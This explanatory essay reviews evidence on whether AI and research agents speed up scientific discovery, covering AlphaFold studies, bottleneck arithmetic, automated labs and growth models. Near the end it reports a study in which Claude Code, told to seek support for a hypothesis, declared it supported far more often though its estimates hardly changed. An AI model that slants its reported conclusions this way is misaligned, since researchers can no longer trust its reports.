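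They counted researchers as adopters from the first time they cited AlphaFold 2 or work that builds on it. They then matched adopters with other structural biologists who had similar fields, locations and publication records, and compared how the two groups changed. For example, if adopters went from 10 structures to 16 while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AlphaFold would be the ratio of 16 to 11, an increase of 45 percent.

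They also followed researchers who adopted three other kinds of highly cited advance: other AI tools for protein prediction, non-AI methods of protein prediction, and other new techniques in structural biology.

| Outcome linked to AlphaFold 2 | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
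| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% (weak evidence) |
| Citations received | +8% | +10% |
| Citations in clinical articles | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Citations in patents | +23% | +34% |

Most of the other techniques had no detectable effect on how many structures individual researchers submitted. This makes the AlphaFold result on structures more convincing, because if productive people simply adopted whatever was new, those who adopted the other techniques should also have submitted more. The AlphaFold group's structures were also less like those already known, although the experimental images were less sharp, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to work with.

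But a biologist who has just started a project to determine a structure has good reason to cite AlphaFold, so the project may have led to the citation instead of the other way round. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish a strict causal link.

The increase in papers is less certain than the increase in structures. Adopters' publication counts were already trending somewhat differently before they adopted AlphaFold, which makes the comparison unreliable for papers. An earlier study that the report cites, Yu (2024), found no increase in papers. AlphaFold therefore seems to have raised the number of new structures a good deal while barely changing the number of papers, so counting only papers would have missed most of its effect.

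The evidence on medicine is mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited by a clinical article, but the researchers and laboratories that produced them saw no increase in clinical citations. The number of patents is also uncertain, because the report's summary lists 607 that cite papers directly linked to AlphaFold, while the full version lists 100. The data end in early 2025, less than four years after AlphaFold's release, which is too soon for most new drugs to have been developed.

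Even the good results are far smaller than some claims about AlphaFold. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describing AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The number comes from assuming that a student would have spent five years on each of 200 million predicted structures, but nobody would have done all that work. The measured gain for people who used AlphaFold was about 45 percent more experimental structures. AlphaFold also had decades of experimental data to learn from, as Nielsen points out, so other fields may gain less.

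### Has progress kept up with output?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that science was producing more papers without progressing faster even before AI arrived. They say scientists published 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, while progress stayed constant or slowed on every available measure. They call this the "production-progress paradox" and expect AI to make it worse. Their evidence comes from five studies, and each measure has problems.

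Park and colleagues measured how "disruptive" papers are. A paper counts as disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the papers it built on. In simplified form:

disruptiveness = (later papers citing only it − later papers citing it and its references) ÷ all later papers citing it

The share of papers that are disruptive is shrinking, but as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, changes in citation habits could produce the same trend. For example, if a later paper has a 2 percent chance of citing any given reference of the paper being scored, and the scored paper has 20 references, then 33 percent of later papers will cite at least one of them and the score will be about 0.34. If the scored paper has 50 references, 64 percent of later papers will cite at least one and the score will be about −0.27, though the paper is no less original. Reference lists have been getting longer, and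 Bekkerman's team found growth in all five disciplines it studied. The measure also classifies AlphaFold as not disruptive.

Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles and found that the count stopped growing in the early 2000s. This could mean that fewer new ideas are appearing, or that authors now describe new ideas in familiar words.

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the later ones seemed about as important as the earlier ones. That is disappointing, given how much science had grown. But the number of prizes each year is limited, so the survey compares only the very best work and leaves out any growth in the number of discoveries just below it. Matt Clancy found that 90 percent of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 percent in 2015.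 This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that they have become more common and wait longer for the same number of prizes.

Bloom and colleagues divided progress by the number of researchers. They found that computer chips, farming and medicine now need many more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. This is probably the strongest evidence of the five, but it depends on measuring progress in percentages. A constant percentage can hide a growing benefit. A 2 percent improvement adds 40 kilograms to the harvest of a field that yields 2 tonnes, but 160 kilograms if the field yields 8 tonnes.

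Together, these studies make a good case that each researcher and each paper adds less to scientific progress than they used to. They don't show that the total rate of discovery has fallen, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call that less clear. If extra papers merely add little, producing more of them with AI wastes effort, but AI would slow science down only if those papers did harm.

### How AI could make it worse

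Kapoor and Narayanan suggest several ways this could happen. One is that scientists can read only so many papers, so when a flood of them arrives they fall back on famous ones, and new ideas get lost. Producing papers faster would then do little to speed up science, because scientists' attention would still be the bottleneck. The citation data from Kusumegi's team are slight evidence against this, since adopters cited less famous work, but they come from a period when the flood had barely begun.

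AI can also slow science through errors. Even before chatbots, misuse of machine learning had led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools. These examples show that a fashionable method can produce many papers but little progress. They are weaker evidence about agents, because agents can also check code. Kapoor and Narayanan list error-finding tools among the remedies.

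The third concerns understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), but others found his write-ups hard to follow. Students then avoided the subject because he had solved the famous problems and the ideas behind his solutions were hard to learn. AI could drive students away from many fields at once in the same way.

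So far, the main AI result in geometry, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, has led to more work by mathematicians. But that was one result with a readable proof, and hundreds of results in a day could still discourage students from starting.

The July 2025 essay said that some AI researchers were named on close to 100 papers a year while progress in the field seemed mostly flat. Little more than a year later, AI models were settling famous open problems in mathematics. Either progress had been faster than it seemed, or it came from a few companies and had little to do with the large number of papers. The second explanation would support the essay's main point that papers are a bad measure of progress, but not its expectation that AI would slow science down.

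A reader reposted the essay on the EA Forum as *How AI could slow scientific progress*. A commenter there objected that it uses an argument about the language models of July 2025 to answer predictions about future AI. The objection is fair for most of the evidence on errors, but it is weaker against the argument about attention, because better models would produce papers even faster.

Blekhman also doubts that AI will speed up science soon, but for a different reason. He compares the situation to the productivity paradox, the long period when businesses bought computers but national productivity statistics hardly moved. If the comparison holds, large gains could still come later, once people have reorganised their work around the technology.

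Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for instance, they accept that AI may well speed up the search for drugs, and ask whether trials can become faster too. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

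This fits the results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It is less pessimistic than the 2025 essay because it treats slow institutions as something to fix. The authors plan to repeat the test as models improve.

### Why the data can't yet show the effect of agents

The research agents of 2026 are mostly too new to appear in any of these studies.

| Study | Data run to | Main AI covered |
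|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | June 2024 | Chatbots from before reasoning models |
| Hao and colleagues | 2025 | Older machine learning |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Early 2025 | AlphaFold 2 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | End of 2025 | Language models of all kinds |

Even the newest data describe older work. A paper from December 2025 may report a project that began in 2023, when nobody had a useful research agent. If agents doubled the discovery rate of two-year projects that began in January 2026, the first results would appear in 2028, although an effect can appear much sooner in mathematics.

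Later data will have different problems. AI writing will become harder to detect as models and authors change, and soon there may be few scientists who work without AI, leaving only a small comparison group. The number of papers will also keep rising simply because papers take less time to write.

A better approach would be to count things that don't depend on how authors write, as the AlphaFold study did with protein structures. Another option is to replicate a random sample of each year's papers. If a field published 1,000 papers in 2024 and half would replicate, it produced about 500 sound findings. If it published 1,500 in 2028 and 40 percent would replicate, it produced about 600, so the number of papers would have risen by 50 percent but the number of sound findings by only 20 percent. Detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 380 replications for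 each of the two years, and SCORE's replications covered 164 papers in total.

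## Which steps limit how much agents can speed up discovery?

Data on whole fields won't show the effect of research agents for years, but we can already use simple arithmetic to estimate how much agents could speed up discovery if some steps of research stay slow.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose a project takes 12 months, with six months spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and six on waiting for cells to grow. If an agent does the desk work ten times as fast, that part takes 0.6 months, but the cells still take six. The whole project then takes 6.6 months, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

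In general, if agents speed up a share p of a project's time by a factor s, that part now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Even an infinitely fast agent would remove only the p/s term, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 here. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

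| Share of time that agents speed up | Gain if they are 10 times as fast | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Making them a hundred times as fast at that half raises the overall speedup only to 1.98. Extending them to 80 percent of the work at the original tenfold speed roughly doubles it, to about 3.6.

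The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the staff already read and write while the cells grow, faster desk work may save no calendar time. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't change the slow steps, but a better plan might need fewer experiments.

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow steps "weak links". For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

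### Better ideas instead of faster tests

A laboratory can also discover more by choosing better ideas to test, even if its experiments run no faster. Suppose it can test 20 ideas a year and 5 percent of them are right. It then has one success a year on average. If an agent helps it choose ideas of which 10 percent are right, it has two. If the agent also lets it finish projects 1.8 times as fast, it would have 3.6.

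Improving the hit rate could increase discoveries much more than saving desk time, since a laboratory that was always right would have 20 successes a year. But successes can differ in value, and an agent could raise the hit rate by suggesting safe ideas, such as drugs already known to work against a similar disease.

There is very little evidence that agents raise hit rates. Google DeepMind cites Co-Scientist's liver fibrosis experiment, which was too small to rule out chance. A laboratory that tests 20 ideas in a year also couldn't tell from those results whether its hit rate had doubled from 5 to 10 percent. It would find nothing 36 percent of the time at the old rate and 12 percent of the time at the new one. Comparing these rates reliably takes about 430 tested ideas in each group, as it did for grants.

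Other evidence suggests that ideas that seem promising as proposals often disappoint when tested. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes a study in which researchers carried out ideas from language models and from people. The ideas that had seemed highly novel as proposals did not hold up. An agent that ranks ideas by how good they sound may therefore do little to raise the share of ideas that succeed.

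### The validation bottleneck

In its July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. The essay borrows its terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Agents are "conjecture machines", but refuting a conjecture usually takes equipment, materials and permission. Google DeepMind says the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening in most disciplines.

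In materials science, AI can propose candidates much faster than laboratories can make and test them. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, says GNoME delivered the equivalent of 800 years of progress in a day, but acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising materials. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would need about a century to test all 380,000.

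Google has a commercial interest in this argument. It makes Co-Scientist, invests in automated laboratories, and has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. The essay recommends that governments pay for scientists' access to agents and for more places to test the agents' ideas, which would make Google's products more valuable. That is more of a reason to be careful about the recommendations than to doubt the claim that ideas aren't enough, because a company that sells tools for generating ideas gains little by admitting this.

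However, adding laboratories is a remedy only if the ideas are worth testing. If one AI hypothesis in a thousand is right, doubling the number of laboratories would mostly double the number of failed experiments, and the bottleneck would be choosing which ideas to test.

### From proofs to patients

The bottleneck matters least in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean can test a formal proof in minutes. But people still have to read the results, which is another limit. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A second component of Aletheia looks for flaws in its proofs and sends them back for revision. Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished problems in a contest in February 2026, and models have since proved far more.

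Whether undigested proofs slow discovery depends on whether people need to understand them. Another agent can build on a formally checked theorem that no person has read, so the number of theorems could keep rising. But people's understanding of mathematics would fall behind, and so might their ability to judge which theorems are valuable.

In computing, a program can often score an idea automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many versions of an algorithm, runs them, keeps those with the highest scores and produces new versions from them. This works well when a run takes seconds. Some questions about AI can only be answered by training a large model, which takes a lot of computing, so if ideas came faster, researchers would have to wait for chips to test them.

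Laboratory biologists have to wait for cells and chemical reactions, and clinical researchers have to wait for patients. If a drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, agents that made the laboratory work instantaneous would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.25. They would help far more by choosing better drugs. If 20 percent of the drugs that entered trials worked instead of 10 percent, the same trials would yield twice as many treatments. Agents might also find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts whether a patient will recover, but researchers would need to follow patients for years to confirm that.

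Some of the delay in medicine comes from institutions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that people and institutions allocate equipment, set limits on experiments and accept legal liability for them. An agent can complete an ethics application in a minute, but a committee still has to approve it.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced an experiment of this kind with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, which is done by mixing DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and chemicals.

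In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that their autonomous lab tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, about 200 a day. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram and produced 27 percent more protein per litre than the best earlier recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

It is hard to say how much of this saving is due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the new recipes use less of both. The methods section lists these smaller amounts as standard for the reactions, so part of the saving may be due to the people who set up the experiment. Halfway through, staff also improved the lysate and DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper containing the $698 recipe. Results improved sharply after these changes. The study didn't compare GPT-5 with human scientists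 or ordinary optimisation software using the same robots.

The researchers also had another language model, acting as a senior scientist, grade the proposed experiments. The best mixtures came from both high-graded and low-graded designs. This is another hint that models are poor at predicting which experiments will work best, though the researchers didn't settle the question.

Most of the mixtures had to sit for 20 hours while the protein formed. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days, so this wait explains little of the six months. Running hundreds of plates, buying chemicals that GPT-5 specified and fixing problems with the liquids presumably took much of the rest. Robots can run many tests at once, but they can't start a round until the previous one has finished, so if each round had required a two-year study of mice, six rounds would have taken 12 years.

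Experiments cost money even when they are automated. Smith and colleagues say that automated laboratories spend most of their money on chemicals and disposable supplies rather than staff. Testing ten times as many mixtures would use roughly ten times as much material. People still prepared and loaded the supplies, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions.

GPT-5 made serious design mistakes on only two of 480 plates. On one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells, so no protein formed. That error wasted one plate, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command in a laboratory can also damage equipment or endanger people.

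A broader measure comes from Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, who reviewed 42 studies. They define the acceleration factor as

experiments needed by the reference method ÷ experiments needed by the algorithm

to reach the same result. The median was 6, so an algorithm typically needed 10 experiments where the reference method needed 60. But the most common reference was choosing experiments at random, which a competent scientist wouldn't do. Most of the comparisons also replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

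The factor measures the reduction in experiments, not in time. An algorithm that learns from every result has to wait for each one, so 10 one-day experiments take 10 days. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 60 random experiments at once and finish in a day. The algorithm would still save a lot of material, and also time where equipment is scarce.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an agent that tries to reduce both the number of rounds and the time each takes. The agent uses quick, low-resolution measurements to predict what a slow, high-resolution one would show, and takes the slow one only when the prediction is too uncertain. In the speed-up formula, this shrinks the part of the project that agents would otherwise not speed up. It works only when the quick measurement helps predict the slow one.

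### Ideas with no quick test

Besides taking time, a test can count against a correct theory for decades. Dwarkesh Patel raises this harder problem in his interview with Nielsen on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

His example, from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is the chemist William Prout. In 1815 Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Most measured weights came close, but chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impurities, but no chemical treatment removed the discrepancy. They then suggested that weights might be multiples of half of hydrogen's, but a better measurement gave 35.46.

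It took about 85 years for the explanation to emerge. Chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that weigh different amounts. About three quarters of its atoms weigh 35 units and a quarter weigh 37, and

0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5

The two behave the same way in chemical reactions, so no chemist could have separated them with the methods of the time. An agent in 1860 that judged theories by how well they fitted the data would have rejected Prout's idea, and each improvement in the data would have made it more confident in rejecting it.

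Nielsen's example of Uranus and Mercury involves a different difficulty. An unseen planet explained the oddity in Uranus's orbit but not the one in Mercury's. Mercury's orbit turned by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers looked for a planet they called Vulcan but didn't find it. As Patel points out, a determined Newtonian could still have said that Vulcan was too small to see or hidden by dust.

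For Mercury, the slow step was finding the right theory. Once Einstein had general relativity, he could account for the missing 43 arcseconds in the planet's orbit. A fast thinker might have found the theory sooner, whereas Prout's supporters needed instruments that didn't exist. Agents could plausibly help more with problems like Mercury's, if somebody lets them work on a new theory of gravity when a small unseen planet looks like the simpler explanation. The mundane explanation is usually right, though. In the 1990s, for example, the Pioneer spacecraft seemed to be violating the laws of gravity, but the accepted explanation is that they gave off slightly more heat in one direction.

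cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, connects this to how developers train AI. A proof is right or wrong, and a pattern fits the data or doesn't, so a program can reward a model for success at either. Nobody has a cheap automatic way to reward the judgement that space is curved and not that a planet is hiding.

Scientists sometimes accept a theory before its key predictions have been tested. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implies that the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers accepted the idea long before anyone measured this shift in 1838. Nielsen attributes this partly to Newton's theory, which accounted for the planets, falling objects and the tides together. An agent could look for theories that unify unrelated facts in this way. But Nielsen doubts that scientists follow any set procedure for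 choosing between theories, and some great physicists never accepted Einstein's view of space and time, so a developer would struggle to turn this kind of judgment into a training signal.

### Would agents keep rival ideas alive?

Agents have one advantage in keeping rival ideas alive, because they have no career to protect by abandoning an unfashionable theory. A funder could have paid an agent to spend 85 years looking for ways to rescue Prout's hypothesis. But agents left to themselves tend to have similar ideas.

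In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields. Each run began with five published papers, and most of the designs could search for more. They measured spread as the average distance between ideas in the same research area, much as Hao's team did for papers. The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from than later human work was, though one of the prompts asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

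Four of the five models were small, but the ideas from GPT-5.4, the most capable, were no more adventurous and had the largest gap from the human papers. Still, thousands of scientists with different data and equipment wrote those papers, and a shared writing style may make the AI ideas look more alike than they are. An average distance also can't show whether the agents had a few very unusual ideas, which may be the ones that matter.

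Using several models makes hypotheses only slightly more varied. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked for ten hypotheses to extend a paper. Ten answers from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten different models to only 3.6. Assigning each agent a research direction diversifies the literature it cites more than the ideas it proposes. When *IdeaTaste* tested this, four of six models cited literature up to three times as diverse as the literature human scientists cited, but their ideas were still less diverse than people's.

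Agents do much better at varying their methods when the question is fixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, a dataset that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex's methods were as varied as those of a sample of the human teams. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, compared with 16 for a typical human team, and its estimates were broadly similar.

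Their study also shows what could go wrong if agents had to defend rival theories. When the researchers gave the agents an anti-immigration viewpoint, the agents changed their methods but reached the same conclusions. But when Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly moved, while the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. A useful defender of Prout would have admitted that chlorine weighed 35.46 and kept looking for a reason, rather than claiming that the measurement confirmed the theory, as Claude Code in effect did with its estimates.

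### Gans's model of what scientists choose to study

Agents could also change which questions people choose. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025) with a line on which every point is a question and nearby questions have similar answers. Science has answered a few of them. In the model, the AI can perfectly answer questions between two answered ones if those two are close enough together, but it can't help beyond the last answered question.

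Suppose doctors know how a drug works at doses up to 50 mg, and a scientist is deciding how much further to go. A result d mg beyond the last one is worth

d − d²/(6q)

where q reflects how much uncertainty doctors will tolerate. The first term grows because a longer step covers more doses. The second term subtracts for the uncertainty about the doses in between. If q is 10 and research costs almost nothing, the best step is 30 mg, which is worth 15. With AI, the uncertainty disappears as long as the step is within the AI's range, so the result is worth the full d.

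| AI's range | Value of a step of that length | Scientist's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 | Ignore the AI and go 30 mg further |
| 20 mg | 20 | Go 20 mg further |
| 40 mg | 40 | Go 40 mg further |

Weak AI changes nothing, moderate AI makes the scientist less ambitious, and strong AI makes her more ambitious than she was without it. Gans considers even the middle case an improvement, because reliable answers across a 20 mg range are worth more to doctors than shaky ones across 30 mg. If research is expensive enough, the middle case disappears.

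The model rewards scientists in proportion to how useful their results are, but real scientists also need publications and citations. cpwalker argues that these come fastest from data-rich questions, where AI is also strongest, so career incentives could push scientists towards safe topics even when AI is very capable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents another economic model. In one of its simulations, automating more research speeds up the growth of knowledge at first, but beyond a certain point growth slows because researchers combine ideas that are too closely related.

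Gans's main assumption is that AI only fills gaps between known results. That assumption fits a tool like AlphaFold better than it fits the models that proved new theorems in 2026. At least one of those theorems disproved a conjecture that most experts probably believed.

### A model of rapid acceleration

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that AI can take over research itself. Its model has two feedback loops. Better technology in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these loops are strong enough to overcome the fact that ideas get harder to find over time.

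Suppose, for example, that technology takes 12 months to double, then 8 months to double again, then 5.3, with each doubling taking two thirds as long as the last. The total never exceeds 36 months, so mathematically, technology doubles infinitely many times within three years. Economists call this a singularity. If each doubling took longer than the last, progress would slow down instead.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of research in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. They say that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

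Under the speed-up formula, if agents do half the work of a project very fast, the project can go at most 2 times as fast. The limit rises to 4 if agents take over half of the remaining work, and to 8 if they do so again. In Gans's model, people always have to take the step beyond what is known, however good the AI gets. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, no part of research has to stay with people, so the share of work that agents can do keeps rising.

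*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models of AI progress for not separating two kinds of improvement. An AI system can become more efficient at tasks it already does, which raises s in the speed-up formula, or become able to do new ones, which raises p. A company could therefore make its agents far more efficient without bringing rapid acceleration much closer, if they still couldn't do the slow steps.

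Agents are already taking over new steps in mathematics and software. Physical tests are harder to speed up, because automating an experiment doesn't remove the time it takes. In the example of the shrinking doublings, suppose that each doubling requires an experiment that takes at least six months. The first doubling would then take 12 months, the second eight, and each later one six. Technology would still double twice a year, which is very fast, but there would be no singularity unless somebody found a way to do without the experiment.
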